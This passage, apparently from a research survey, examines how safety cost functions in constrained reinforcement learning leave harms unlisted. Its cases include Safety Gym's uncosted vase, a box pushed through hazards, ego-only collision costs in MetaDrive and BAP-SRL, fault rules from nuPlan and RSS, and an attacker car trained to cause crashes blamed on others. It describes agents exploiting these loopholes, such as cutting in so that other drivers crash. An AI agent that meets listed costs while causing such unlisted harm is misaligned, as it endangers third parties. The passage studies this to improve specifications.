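Those paths are more likely to pass the vase. When Safety Gym places objects at random, it keeps a clear radius around each one. The default radii (0.4 for a hazard and 0.15 for a vase) are larger than the objects (0.3 and 0.1), so a vase should always start outside every hazard. Safety Gym therefore has no equivalent of the house with the shelf inside the zone, where the constraint protected the vases. A robot that stays out of the hazards spends all its time on the part of the floor where the vase is. If the hazards cover a fraction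 $h$ of the floor, a robot that roams at random would meet the vase $1/(1-h)$ times as often once it keeps out of them, or about 11% more often if they cover a tenth. Robots that head for goals don't roam at random, so this is only a rough guide to the direction of the effect.

Poor performance, by contrast, can reduce damage, because a robot that hardly moves won't break much. On the Doggo environments, PPO-Lagrangian's return was 0.0 when normalized by PPO's, and Ray and colleagues report that the constrained algorithms struggled to learn to walk safely. A fair comparison would count vase contacts per goal reached, since otherwise a robot that fails at its task would seem safe.

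### Does a constraint only move the alignment problem?

Ray and colleagues anticipated a broader version of this worry and answered it in the paper. The critique starts from the alignment problem, the problem of making an agent act as its user intends. An agent can do something unsafe in pursuit of a reward that looks right but is wrong. Constrained reinforcement learning still requires somebody to write a reward, and usually a cost function as well, and an agent can satisfy a faulty cost function and still be unsafe. Critics therefore see a constraint as "simply moving the alignment problem around instead of solving it". They would rather learn objectives from human data, or discourage side effects in general, because a hand-written specification can accidentally encourage harm as well as leave harms out.

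Ray and colleagues reply in part that people can learn cost functions from human data too. They also conjecture that learned constraints carry over to new tasks, that separate constraints make safety requirements easier to learn, and that agents will meet those requirements more robustly.

They argue that a learning algorithm needs less data if it exploits the structure of its problem, because it searches a narrower set of solutions. One such structure is the division of the behavior specification into "do"s, which go in the reward, and "don't"s, which go in the constraints. The conjecture about transfer rests on a difference between the two parts. A reward for assembling widgets is of little use for learning to assemble doodads, whereas the rule against striking people applies to both tasks.

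This seems right about the rules that are on the list, but a cost function reused in a new task keeps its omissions. The Goal level-1 cost function, which counts only time in hazards, would work unchanged in the Push environments, but it still wouldn't count contact with vases or pillars there. The conjecture about robustness likewise concerns how reliably an agent meets a requirement already specified.

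The critics are right that a constraint doesn't solve the problem of specification, but it doesn't make the problem worse, because a penalty inside the reward would omit the vase too. The constraint does make the result look more reassuring. Ray and colleagues defend thresholds partly by arguing that safety requirements usually reach a saturation point, beyond which lowering the cost doesn't make the system meaningfully safer. That holds if the cost covers the harms that matter, but in Goal level 1 a robot can reach a listed cost of zero without anyone having checked the vase.

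The paper also proposes two transfer experiments. One changes the task but keeps the safety requirements, as in the widget case. The other changes the requirements but keeps the task, and can use the level-1 and level-2 environments as the pair. For the Goal task, this second experiment would train a robot where vases carry no cost, then move it to an arena where they do, to test whether it can adapt quickly.

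In a similar but more extreme experiment, Tomilin and colleagues first trained robots with no constraint on the hardest level of several tasks, then applied constrained algorithms for the second half of training. This worked badly for a robotic arm that reaches for targets among flat hazards, where all but one of the methods ended above the cost limit. For a two-legged walker stepping between hazard zones, it worked better than training with the constraint from the start, which had made the walker too cautious to use its cost allowance. Adding a forgotten hazard to the list later may therefore be harder for some tasks than including it from the beginning.

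### The free vase after 2019

In 2023, Ji and colleagues rebuilt Safety Gym as Safety-Gymnasium, replacing simulation software that was no longer supported and adding robots, tasks and algorithms. Their general description assigns a cost to touching or displacing a vase and, "in the general setting", to touching a pillar. The level-1 environments remain exceptions. The Goal task has eight hazards with a cost and one vase without, and the Push task has two hazards with a cost and one pillar without. At level 2, the Goal task has ten vases, and the documentation lists contact and velocity as their active costs, so a vase's final displacement still appears to be free.

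The exception also appears in a new kind of task, Safety-Gymnasium's *multi goal* environments, where two robots each head for a target of their own color and must avoid hazards and each other. Level 1 again has one vase, which both robots sense but which adds nothing to either robot's cost.

Much of the later research on these benchmarks has tried to reduce the cost, sometimes to zero. In *AutoCost*, He, Zhao and Liu (2023) observed that two constrained algorithms, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, kept incurring some cost in Safety Gym even with a threshold of zero. A negative threshold helped CPO but greatly reduced its reward, and it made no difference to PPO-Lagrangian. Penalizing every step that brought the robot nearer to a hazard also had mixed results. They concluded that the cost function itself needed to change, and searched automatically for a better one.

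The search starts from 50 random candidates, each a tiny neural network with 41 parameters that produces an extra cost to add to the original. The program trains robots with each candidate, keeps the 10% that led to the lowest original cost, changes those at random, and repeats. If more than 10% reach zero original cost, it keeps the ones with the highest reward. With the winning candidate, PPO-Lagrangian reached a cost of zero in every environment tested, including ones with pillars or with robots not used in the search. Reward fell, which He and colleagues describe as a trade-off between safety and performance.

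Zero here means zero listed cost. Each environment has one type of constraint, either hazards or pillars. To keep the search small, they gave the extra cost function only the sensor readings related to that constraint. If the arena contained a vase with no listed cost, the evolved function would have no input that registers it, and nothing in the search would favor a candidate that protected it. The robots in the pillar environments still incurred the original cost for touching pillars, so their success there isn't general caution either.

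The extra cost could still affect unlisted objects. He and colleagues mapped it and found that it was high next to hazards, so it works as a safety margin. (The largest hand-tuned margin they tested also brought the listed cost to zero, but earned less reward.) A wider margin would keep the robot away from a vase just beside a hazard, but would also confine its trips to the remaining floor, where the robot would pass other vases more often. The three-route house had the same mix of incidental protection and displacement. He and colleagues report only reward and listed cost, so neither effect would appear in their results.

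### Harm done through the box

In the Push task, the robot can also do damage with the box. Ray and colleagues describe the hazard cost as a penalty for the agent entering a hazard, and a comment in the 2019 code describes the switch as keeping the robot out of hazardous areas. Safety-Gymnasium specifies that the pillar cost applies when the agent touches a pillar. Read literally, these rules let the robot park the box in a hazard or scrape it along a pillar without penalty, as long as its own body stays clear.

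Part of Safety Gym's default cost for vases depends on the vase's own speed, so a vase knocked over by a box should count as much as one knocked over by the robot. But none of the standard Push environments contains a vase, so this rule never applies in the standard versions of the task where indirect damage is easiest.

Tomilin and colleagues' CRAX (June 2026) makes Safety-Gymnasium's navigation tasks harder by adding denser hazards and, at the higher levels of Push, a moving goal. In the Goal task, the robot incurs a cost both for driving through non-solid hazards and for hitting solid ones. For Push, CRAX states a rule that the earlier versions only implied. Only contact between the agent and a hazard adds to the cost, and "the block passes through hazards freely".

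There are practical reasons to assign a cost when the robot enters a hazard but not when the block does. The robot controls its own body directly and can move the block only by bumping it, so a task that assigned costs for both might be too hard for current methods to learn. But the reward in CRAX's Push task rises as the block gets closer to the goal, whatever path it takes. If the hazard were a fire and the block a crate of paper, a robot that pushed the crate into the flames and stopped at the edge would earn reward for moving the crate closer to the goal and incur no cost.

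## Driving simulators that charge only for the learning car's own collisions

Just as the robot in the Push task can do damage through the box it pushes, a car can do damage through other drivers, who may hit each other when they brake or swerve to avoid it. In simulated training, the agent usually controls one car, the ego vehicle, while the other traffic follows fixed rules or recorded routes. Three safety costs written for this setting between 2021 and 2026 count only the ego vehicle's own collisions, near misses or departures from the road. If the ego vehicle makes two other cars crash into each other, the crash itself adds nothing to the cost.

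### What the cost functions count

*MetaDrive* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulator that assembles roads from blocks such as ramps, curves and roundabouts and fills them with traffic. The learning car earns a reward of 1 for each meter it moves forward, plus up to 0.1 per step for speed. The tasks for testing constrained methods add traffic cones, barriers and broken-down cars to the road. Each time step in which the learning car collides with a vehicle, an obstacle, a sidewalk or a building adds 1 to the cost. A collision doesn't end the episode in these tasks, so the car can keep driving and earning reward. The cost threshold is an average of 1 per episode.

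As Li and colleagues word it, the rule treats ramming another car the same as being rammed by one. It does not cover collisions between two other vehicles. The agent does sense the cars around it, through 240 distance readings that reach 50 meters, so their situation resembles that of Safety Gym's free vase.

The constraint itself works reasonably well here. Li and colleagues added the cost to SAC, a standard learning algorithm, in two ways. When they subtracted the cost from the reward, the agent learned quickly but the cost peaked during training. With the Lagrangian method, the agent improved while keeping the cost within the limit.

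*SafeRL-Kit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compares constrained algorithms in MetaDrive at twice the original traffic density. It first defines the cost broadly, as 1 if a step is unsafe and 0 otherwise, but in MetaDrive the cost is 1 only if the vehicle collides or leaves the road. This narrower version omits a pile-up behind the ego vehicle, which the broad definition would cover. The target is also stricter than Li and colleagues' threshold, because the car should reach its destination as fast as possible with zero cost at every step. An agent could meet that target and still cause crashes behind it, and denser traffic gives it more drivers to disturb.

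*BAP-SRL* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, January 2026) uses a more elaborate cost. It trains a car to cross an intersection while a cyclist runs a red light, a second car follows one meter behind, and a third car alongside changes lanes freely. Each of these three road users has its own constraint, with a cost of 50 if the learning car collides with it and a near-miss cost equal to the probability of a collision times its harm. That probability is zero while a collision is more than 1.5 seconds away and rises toward 1 as the time shrinks.

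Lian and colleagues define harm as the change in the ego vehicle's own speed. For a road user of mass $m_i$ moving at relative speed $\Delta v$, this is

$$H_i=\frac{m_i}{m_{\text{ego}}+m_i}\,\Delta v.$$

Suppose the ego vehicle weighs 1,600 kg and a cyclist with a bicycle weighs 80 kg. In a collision at a relative speed of 10 m/s, the car's speed changes by about 0.5 m/s and the cyclist's by about 9.5 m/s, but the cost includes only the car's change. Hitting another 1,600 kg car would change the ego vehicle's speed by 5 m/s, so the formula assigns a near miss with a car about ten times the cost of one with a cyclist. Lian and colleagues compensate in part by giving the cyclist's constraint priority during training. With a multiplier of 1 and no immediate danger, that constraint has a weight of 0.5, compared with 0.18 for the car alongside and 0.12 for the car behind.

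In tests, 9% of crossings with their method ended in a collision, compared with 23% for the ordinary Lagrangian method and 44% for PPO without a constraint. They also report near-miss risk, speed, time to the destination and smoothness. A crash between the cyclist and the car alongside would not raise the collision cost.

### A cut-in that costs nothing

The following scene takes place on a three-lane road, with the kind of obstacles that MetaDrive scatters on its maps.

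1. The ego vehicle drives at 20 m/s in the right lane, and a row of traffic cones blocks the lane ahead. Another car, the follower, approaches in the middle lane at 25 m/s. A third car drives beside the follower in the left lane.
2. The ego vehicle moves into the middle lane, 6 meters ahead of the follower. The gap shrinks by 5 meters each second, so the two cars will touch in 1.2 seconds if neither driver reacts.
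3. The follower's driver needs a second to react, which leaves 1 meter. Losing 5 m/s within that distance takes a deceleration of $5^2/(2\cdot 1)=12.5$ m/s², and tires on a dry road manage about 8.
4. The follower swerves left and hits the third car.
5. The ego vehicle passes the cones and continues at 20 m/s.

MetaDrive's and SafeRL-Kit's rules both assign zero cost at every step because the ego vehicle touched nothing and stayed on the road. A multiplier only scales that cost, so it cannot discourage the maneuver.

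The ego vehicle could instead stop before the cones and let the traffic pass. This also has zero cost, so the choice depends on the reward. Over a whole trip in MetaDrive, the rewards for moving forward and for speed each add up to an amount that depends only on the distance covered. Waiting lowers the return because of the discount factor, which is 0.99 per step. If the ego vehicle waits 20 steps, its later rewards are worth $0.99^{20}\approx 0.82$ as much, a loss of about 18% that it avoids by cutting in.

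Lian and colleagues' near-miss cost would catch part of this. Just after the lane change, a collision with the follower is 1.2 seconds away and the cost is about 0.5 per step. By the time the follower's driver reacts, it is about 9 per step. At 20 steps per second, the cost for that second totals roughly 80. Lian and colleagues' limits per episode for their three road users are 100, 20 and 20, so that second would exceed two of them. An agent that respected those limits would leave a larger gap, which would make the third car safer. But this protection is incidental, because the near-miss cost would be the same if the follower had swerved into an empty lane.

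| What the other drivers do after the cut-in | MetaDrive cost | SafeRL-Kit cost | BAP-SRL cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The follower brakes in time | 0 | 0 | Near miss |
| The follower hits the ego vehicle from behind | 1 per step, if being hit counts | 1 per step, if being hit counts | Near miss, plus 50 |
| The follower swerves and hits the third car | 0 | 0 | Near miss |
| The follower brakes in time, and the car behind it doesn't | 0 | 0 | Near miss |

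The table also shows how the ego vehicle's cost depends on the skill and luck of the drivers around it. The ego vehicle may incur a collision cost if the follower is slow to steer away, but it incurs none if the follower swerves in time, even when the follower then hits another car.

Whether this unlisted harm is also displacement depends, as in the three-route house, on what the ego vehicle would have done without the cost. Traffic cones are light, so an agent trained on reward alone might drive through them and lose little speed. Once touching a cone has a cost, the middle lane becomes the better option, so the cost endangers the third car. If the obstacle were a broken-down truck, the harm would not be displacement, because an agent with no safety cost would also steer around it. The ego-only cost can also reduce harm to others. If being hit from behind counts, a constrained agent has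 a reason to avoid the tightest cut-ins, and the cars behind it need to swerve less often.

It is hard to guess how often a scene like this occurs in training, because that depends on how the simulated follower reacts. MetaDrive's standard traffic follows rules for cruising, changing lanes and emergency stops, and responds to the ego vehicle. Such a follower would probably brake in its lane instead of swerving in alarm as in step 4. In the mode that replays recorded traffic, the other cars don't react and would drive into the ego vehicle. An agent may therefore learn that other drivers always make room or that they never do, whereas real drivers sometimes make room badly.

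The test suggested for Safety Gym's free vase also looks easy to run in MetaDrive. Li and colleagues give every vehicle there a physical body that takes part in collision detection, so a researcher could count contacts between the other cars. Li and colleagues' crash rate counts episodes in which the ego vehicle crashes into others.

### What a 2021 review found in driving rewards

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to driving, 10 of them in depth, mostly by writing to the researchers. They also proposed eight checks for reward functions, one of which is to look for missing outcomes that matter. They cite the argument in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that leaving something out "implicitly expresses indifference" to it. In Knox and colleagues' example, a car rewarded for progress but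 not for passenger comfort may learn to accelerate and brake harshly.

Knox and colleagues' list of what a driving reward should cover includes progress, time, collisions, traffic law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects outside the vehicle, such as those on people in other cars. By this standard, a cost that counts only the learning car's own collisions lacks an attribute, although they treat failing this check as a warning that calls for a closer look.

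They got more alarming results for collisions that were in the reward. For each reward function, they compared the total reward of a car that drives normally and crashes halfway to its destination with that of a car that stays parked. Nine of the ten papers gave enough information for the calculation, and in seven of those nine, the car that crashed earned more.

For the other two, they calculated how much risk the reward tolerates. Let $G$ be the total reward of a trip, and let $p$ be the chance of success at which driving is exactly as good as staying parked:

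$$G_{\text{parked}}=p\,G_{\text{success}}+(1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}.$$

Suppose a successful trip is worth 10, a crash −100 and staying parked 0. Driving and parking then score equally at a success rate of $p=10/11$, or ten successful trips per crash. If the trip is 2 km long and the crash comes halfway, that is one crash every 21 km. Knox and colleagues compared such distances with police-reported crash rates for American drivers. None of the nine rewards required driving more safely than a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old. Even under the most risk-averse reward, driving would score better than parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as their estimate for such a teenager.

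The figure describes which drivers the reward would score above a parked car, and the trained cars may have driven much better than those drivers. The estimate for drunk teenagers is also rough, because Knox and colleagues multiplied the crash rate of 16- and 17-year-olds by 37, a risk factor from another study. But the error would have to be enormous to close a gap of 2,000. One of the nine papers covers cars trained for a racing video game, and Knox and colleagues say that real-world standards shouldn't apply to it.

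Small crash penalties are useful because a large one can stop an agent from learning to drive at all. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true size as the driving improves. Unlike a Lagrangian multiplier, this penalty has a fixed final size.

MetaDrive's own reward, from the same year, would fail the parked-car test. In the tasks without a safety cost, a crash ends the trip and subtracts 5 from the reward, which the car makes up by driving five meters. Li and colleagues left better reward design to future work.

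In their 2026 intersection study, Lian and colleagues subtract 100 from the reward for a collision and add up to 3 per step for keeping to a target speed. At half that speed, a car earns 1.5 per step and offsets the collision penalty in about 67 steps, or 3.4 seconds at 20 steps per second, ignoring some smaller deductions. A crossing takes about 17 seconds, and a car that stands still loses 0.5 per step. So the reward alone still gives a car that crashes halfway through the crossing a higher total than one that never moves.

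With constraints, safety no longer depends on the reward alone. At a cost of 50 per collision and a limit of 0.1, each road user's constraint allows about one collision in 500 crossings. Anyone can see that rate and object to it, which is an improvement over a risk tolerance that Knox and colleagues had to work out backward from the reward. The trained car's 9% collision rate was about 15 times what the three limits together allow. The constraints also still leave out crashes that don't involve the ego vehicle, because each one covers only collisions or near misses with it.

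Ordinary debugging may not expose the omission. Knox and colleagues asked researchers how they had designed their rewards, and all eight teams that described their process had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the agent drove well enough. Trial and error catches faults that show up in the metrics or in the behavior the designer watches. A crash between other cars behind the ego vehicle changes neither its reward nor its collision rate, so the designer would have to watch the traffic behind it to notice.

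Knox and colleagues' most ambitious suggestion would count the damage to the third car, whichever car hit it. They propose a reward measured in money, equal to the expected change in net profit across everyone with a stake in the trip. For deaths, a designer could use official figures such as the U.S. Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life, which was $11.6 million in 2020.

### Adding other drivers' outcomes to the reward

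Social value orientation is a more developed repair. The term comes from social psychology, where it describes how much weight a person gives to other people's outcomes compared with their own. Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2021), in *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving*, express it as an angle $\phi$ and use it to combine two rewards:

$$R_i=r_i\cos\phi_i+r_i^-\sin\phi_i.$$

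Here $r_i$ is car $i$'s own reward and $r_i^-$ is the total reward of the other vehicles, as car $i$ perceives it. At an angle of 0° the car maximizes only its own reward, at 90° it maximizes only the others' reward, and at 45° it gives both the same weight.

In the cut-in scene, suppose that moving in front of the follower gains the ego vehicle 3 units of reward and has a 5% chance of causing a crash that does 100 units of harm to the other drivers. The expected harm is 5 units. The car holds back if $5\sin\phi>3\cos\phi$, or $\tan\phi>0.6$, which requires an angle $\phi$ above about 31°. If the gain were 6, the angle would have to exceed about 50°. As with any fixed penalty, a large enough gain still leads the car to make the dangerous maneuver.

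It also works only if the crash lowers $r_i^-$. Toghi and colleagues define a human driver's contribution through a measure such as speed, and give it less weight the farther away the driver is. If speed is the only measure, a wrecked car and a stalled one lower the reward equally. They also add a bonus when a particular car succeeds in merging onto the highway. This bonus has roughly ten times the influence of the other terms, so their altruistic cars learn mostly from one listed benefit to one road user rather than from the effects on everyone nearby.

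### Who crashed in the merging experiments

Toghi and colleagues tested this in a simulated highway merge. A car on the entrance ramp needs a gap in traffic made up of 4 autonomous cars and 20 simulated human drivers. The human drivers follow standard formulas for keeping their distance and changing lanes, with a degree of politeness drawn from data on real people. No vehicle may stop, so a car that fails to merge hits the barrier at the end of the ramp. The autonomous cars were selfish, cooperative only toward each other, or altruistic toward everyone. Toghi and colleagues evaluated the trained cars in 2,000 new episodes and counted those with at least one crash involving any vehicle.

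Most merges by a human-driven car on the ramp failed when the autonomous cars were selfish or cooperated only with each other. An autonomous car on the ramp took more risks, but more than a third of its merges still failed among selfish cars. When the merging driver was human and all the autonomous cars were altruistic, 12.2% of merges failed and 12.8% of episodes had a crash. These rates were 74.4% and 74.5% when only the car best placed to open the gap was altruistic.

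The victim was nearly always the merging car. Since a failed merge ends at the barrier, the last two pairs of numbers imply that only 0.6% and 0.1% of episodes had a crash without a failed merge. Toghi and colleagues also plotted the crashes that didn't involve the merging car and concluded that the vehicles could drive well enough to avoid each other. Selfish cars therefore caused harm more simply here than in the cut-in scene. They didn't make room, and the merging car crashed without touching them, so an ego-only collision cost would record nothing.

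Other kinds of crashes aren't always so rare. In a separate comparison of what information to give the cars, the version with the fewest failed merges (1.7%) had a crash in 8.3% of episodes. At least 6.6% of episodes therefore had a crash even though the merge succeeded, and the comparison doesn't show which cars were involved.

The same group repeated the merge in *Altruistic Maneuver Planning for Cooperative Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-agent Advantage Actor-Critic* (Toghi, Valiente and colleagues, 2021), with a different learning algorithm, all human drivers selfish, and 3,000 test episodes. They compared selfish autonomous cars (an angle of 0) with altruistic ones (45°). When the autonomous cars were selfish, the merging car in most episodes either crashed after about 220 meters or got stuck on the ramp. When they were altruistic, it merged and traveled about 450 meters. Altruism also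 reduced the number of episodes with a collision and raised the average distance that all vehicles covered.

Both experiments support the modest claim that a car rewarded for other drivers' success will cause less of one unlisted harm. They come from one research group, use one kind of road, and simulate human drivers with formulas. In the first, Toghi and colleagues designed the scenario so that no autonomous car could open the gap alone, which maximizes the contrast between selfish and altruistic traffic. Neither experiment trains a car with a constraint on its own collisions, so neither tests for displacement.

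In a typical episode, an altruistic car slows down and holds back the traffic behind it so that the merging car can enter, and sometimes it also changes lanes. Braking in front of a line of cars can itself make the cars behind crash. Toghi and colleagues raise a related objection, that a large group of vehicles loses time for the sake of one. They answer it by measuring distance traveled, and found that both human-driven and autonomous cars went farther with altruistic traffic than with selfish traffic.

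Toghi and colleagues trained cars at many angles and chose the one with the lowest average of the percentage of episodes with a crash and the percentage with a failed merge. The best angle lay between pure selfishness and full altruism. They counted crashes by any vehicle, and a designer who counted only the learning car's crashes would have had no reason to prefer that angle.

If the ego vehicle's reward counts everyone's outcomes, it also falls when two other drivers crash for reasons unrelated to the ego vehicle. Giving distant drivers less weight reduces this noise but doesn't remove it, and a cost based on fault would have to separate the crashes a car caused from those it only witnessed. In the group's next paper, *Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving*, Valiente, Toghi and colleagues (2022) trained altruistic cars among aggressive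 human drivers and added a filter that removes high-risk actions from the cars' choices. They argue that coordination often involves risk, because an action that works well when every driver cooperates can cause a crash when one doesn't.

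## Collision lists based on who was at fault

Many driving benchmarks use an even shorter list of hazards, which includes a collision only if the ego vehicle caused it. These benchmarks still don't count a crash between two other cars, and they may not count one in which another car hits the ego vehicle.

### Fault at the moment of contact

The best-known rules of this kind come from nuPlan, a simulator and benchmark built from recorded driving in four cities. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, apply a version of them in BehaviorBench, a set of 2,000 test scenarios. A planner (the software that chooses the car's path) scores zero in a scenario if it causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal. The rules for fault are:

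| Type of contact | Condition | Is the ego vehicle at fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle stopped | Its speed is below 0.1 m/s | No |
| Other car stopped | The other car's speed is below 0.1 m/s | Yes |
| From behind | The other car is in the 30° sector behind | Only during a lane change |
| Ahead | The other car is in the 60° cone ahead, and the gap is closing faster than 0.5 m/s | Yes |
| From the side | Any other contact with a car | Only during a lane change |
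| Pedestrian or cyclist | Any contact | Always |

Distelzweig and colleagues count the ego vehicle as changing lanes only if it overlaps at least two lanes and drifts sideways by more than 0.3 meters relative to its heading. They require the drift so that they don't blame a car for following a narrow or curved road. *V-Max* (2025), a training framework, uses a blunter version of nuPlan's criteria, in which a car that occupies several lanes is at fault.

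These rules depend on the positions and speeds of the cars around the moment of contact, so a driver can create a danger and still escape blame. In the cut-in scene from the previous section, the follower would reach the ego vehicle 1.2 seconds after the lane change. If the ego vehicle is still drifting across the line at that point, it is at fault. If it has already straightened out in the middle lane, the contact counts as coming from behind and the ego vehicle is blameless. A faster cut-in is therefore better for its record. Similarly, a car that drives straight across a junction without the right of way, and takes a hit in the side, isn't at fault under the table. (BehaviorBench doesn't yet simulate traffic lights or stop signs.)

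Distelzweig and colleagues use fault only for scoring. The reward that trains their own driving policies subtracts a penalty for every collision, whoever caused it.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A more careful account of fault looks at what each driver did before the crash. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed one, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), at Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems. RSS expresses the legal duty of reasonable care mathematically, through five rules: don't hit a car from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't take the right of way by force, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid any accident you can avoid without causing another.

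The first rule requires a safe following distance. Suppose the rear car drives at speed $v_r$ and the front car at $v_f$, in the same direction. The rear driver needs a response time $\rho$, during which the rear car may accelerate by up to $a$. After that it brakes at a rate of at least $b_{\min}$, while the front car brakes at a rate of at most $b_{\max}$. The smallest safe gap is

$$d_{\min}=\max\Big(0,\; v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\Big).$$

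The first three terms are the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last is the distance the front car needs. With both cars at 20 m/s, a response time of 1 second, $a=2$, $b_{\min}=5$ and $b_{\max}=8$ m/s², the safe gap is 44.4 meters.

When the gap gets too small, RSS prescribes a "proper response". The rear car must brake at $b_{\min}$ or harder after its response time, and the front car must not brake harder than $b_{\max}$. When two cars are side by side, a car moving toward the other must stop doing so. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that if every car on a multi-lane road responds properly, no cars collide.

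The value of $b_{\max}$ determines how hard a stop the rear driver must be prepared for. If a regulator lowered it to 6 m/s², the safe gap in the example would shrink to about 36 meters, and a front car that braked at 8 m/s² could then be hit by a rear car that had met every requirement. If $b_{\max}$ were infinite, the rear driver would have to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose these numbers.

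RSS also requires a driver to make an evasive maneuver if another car fails to respond properly and the maneuver would prevent a collision. The maneuver must stay within the limits on acceleration and must not break the driver's own duties toward any third car. A driver therefore has no duty to swerve if the only way to avoid one crash is to cause another.

Under RSS, two drivers in the cut-in scene are at fault for different things. With the same parameters, the follower at 25 m/s needs a gap of about 74 meters behind a car at 20 m/s. The ego vehicle left 6 meters, so it should have stopped moving into the lane. The follower then broke its duty to the third car by swerving into it. But RSS assigns responsibility between pairs of cars, and only the follower and the third car collided. A cost for at-fault collisions would therefore be zero for the ego vehicle, even with RSS as the test of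 fault. A cost for every improper response would penalize the cut-in itself, whether or not anyone crashed, and would incidentally protect the third car.

### Three scenes under three costs

The table compares an any-contact cost like MetaDrive's, a fault-based cost that uses the BehaviorBench rules, and a whole-traffic cost that counts every collision between any vehicles. To keep the comparison simple, each collision that counts adds 1 to the cost.

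| Scene | Any-contact cost | Fault-based cost | Whole-traffic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ego vehicle brakes hard and the follower hits it from behind | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The ego vehicle cuts in and the follower swerves into a third car | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The ego vehicle hits a stopped car | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two ego-only costs lead to different behavior in the first scene. Suppose the ego vehicle has almost missed its exit, and braking hard to make it would gain 3 units of reward, with a 10% chance that the car behind hits it. With a multiplier of 50, an any-contact cost gives an expected penalty of 5, so the ego vehicle drives on to the next exit. With a fault-based cost, the penalty is zero at any multiplier, so the ego vehicle brakes. The any-contact cost protects the people in the car behind only because their crash also involves the ego vehicle.

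Under RSS, fault in this scene would depend on how hard the ego vehicle braked. The follower had to keep enough distance for braking up to $b_{\max}$, but the ego vehicle broke its own duty if it braked harder than that.

### What a car can't prevent

Designers have good reasons to leave blameless crashes off the list. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a car on a highway surrounded by other cars. It cannot guarantee that none of them will hit it, and forbidding such situations "amounts to staying in the parking lot". They also reject a rule that a car may change lanes only if nobody else has to adjust, because in most societies a car that obeyed it would block traffic.

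A constraint that counts every collision, regardless of fault, can teach an agent to stay parked. Suppose that another driver hits the agent's car in 2% of trips however it drives, and the threshold allows an average of 0.01 collisions per trip. Every policy that makes the trip exceeds the limit, so the Lagrangian method keeps raising the multiplier. If a parked car gets hit less often, the penalty eventually outweighs any reward for driving, and the agent stays put. A higher threshold would avoid this, but would also allow more collisions that the car could have prevented.

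Recorded traffic makes the problem worse. *TreeIRL* (2025), a planner tested in nuPlan, drives among replayed traffic. If it goes slightly slower than the recorded human driver, a car behind may hit it, though a real driver probably would not. Its evaluation therefore counts only collisions that the ego vehicle could have avoided by slowing down, and treats rear collisions as a measure of progress and humanlike driving more than of safety. In such a simulator, a cost on any contact would teach the agent to match the recorded driver's speed.

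CARLA, another driving simulator, does the opposite and counts a collision against the agent even when another vehicle hits it from behind. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) report in *CaRL* that being hit from behind is one of their planner's two main failure modes in CARLA, in scenarios where another car runs a red light. When they trained the planner in nuPlan, they ignored collisions that happened while the ego vehicle was stationary, since it can't avoid some of them.

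Even so, a driver who isn't at fault can still cause harm. Distelzweig and colleagues trained one network to drive in several styles and found that the cautious style collided slightly more often than the normal one. Both styles had the same collision penalty, but the cautious one aimed for a much lower speed. They suggest that hesitating in dense traffic can itself create unsafe situations.

### An attacking car rewarded for other drivers' faults

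A fault rule can also be used as a training goal. In *Generating Socially Acceptable Perturbations for Efficient Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2020) trained a car to cause crashes in which another car was at fault. They did this to test self-driving software, and they suggest using the crashes to train better policies.

The victim was a car that had already learned to drive on a simulated three-lane highway, with a safety check that could override its actions. The attacker started nearby and could observe the victim's position, speed and actions, but not its policy. It received a reward of 1 if the victim was at fault and made no attempt to avoid the crash, and 0.5 if the victim did try. If the other car was at fault, the attacker lost 1 or 0.5 on the same basis. These values were slightly smaller when two cars moved into the same lane at once and shared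 the blame. The victim could crash with any car, not just the attacker. The attacker also lost 0.05 at each time step and 1 if it lost contact with the victim.

Zhang and colleagues tested the victim over a million episodes with and without the attacker. The attacker raised the number of crashes for which the victim was at fault from 51 to 1,172 with 10 cars on the road, from 69 to 755 with 15 cars, and from 45 to 677 with 20 cars. Crashes remained rare, at about one episode in 850 in the worst case, but the victim had seemed much safer without the attacker.

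Most of these crashes were between the victim and the attacker. With 10 cars, 96 of the 1,172 crashes involved the victim and another car, although some of those would have happened anyway. The clearest cases of the attacker causing a crash without touching anyone are the 35 in which the victim changed lanes into a third car without trying to abort. There were no crashes of that type without the attacker.

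The attacker wasn't always blameless. With 10 cars, there were also 657 crashes in which the other car was at fault but had tried to avoid the collision. The reward may explain some of them, because it penalized the attacker 0.5 for such a crash, the same as for ten time steps of waiting and half as much as for letting the victim get away.

Zhang and colleagues based their fault rules on RSS but considered only the last time step before the crash. If neither car was on a lane marking at that step, the rear car was at fault. An attacker could therefore cut in, straighten out, brake and collect the reward, as in the nuPlan-style loophole. Full RSS would require looking back to when the gap first became unsafe, and Zhang and colleagues recommend giving the attacker a network with memory for this.

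The experiment shows that a learning car can find ways to make other drivers crash and get blamed for it, at least when it earns reward for doing so. An ordinary planner with a fault-based cost gains nothing from another driver's crash, so it would risk one only if the maneuver got it to its destination faster, as in the cut-in. Its incentive is therefore weaker than the attacker's.

The victim's behavior is also evidence for fault-based rules. The victim was trained with the same penalty for every collision. In one episode, it hit the car in front when it could instead have let the car behind hit it. Zhang and colleagues think their attack works partly because the victim's reward did not account for responsibility.

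### Planners optimized on fault-based scores

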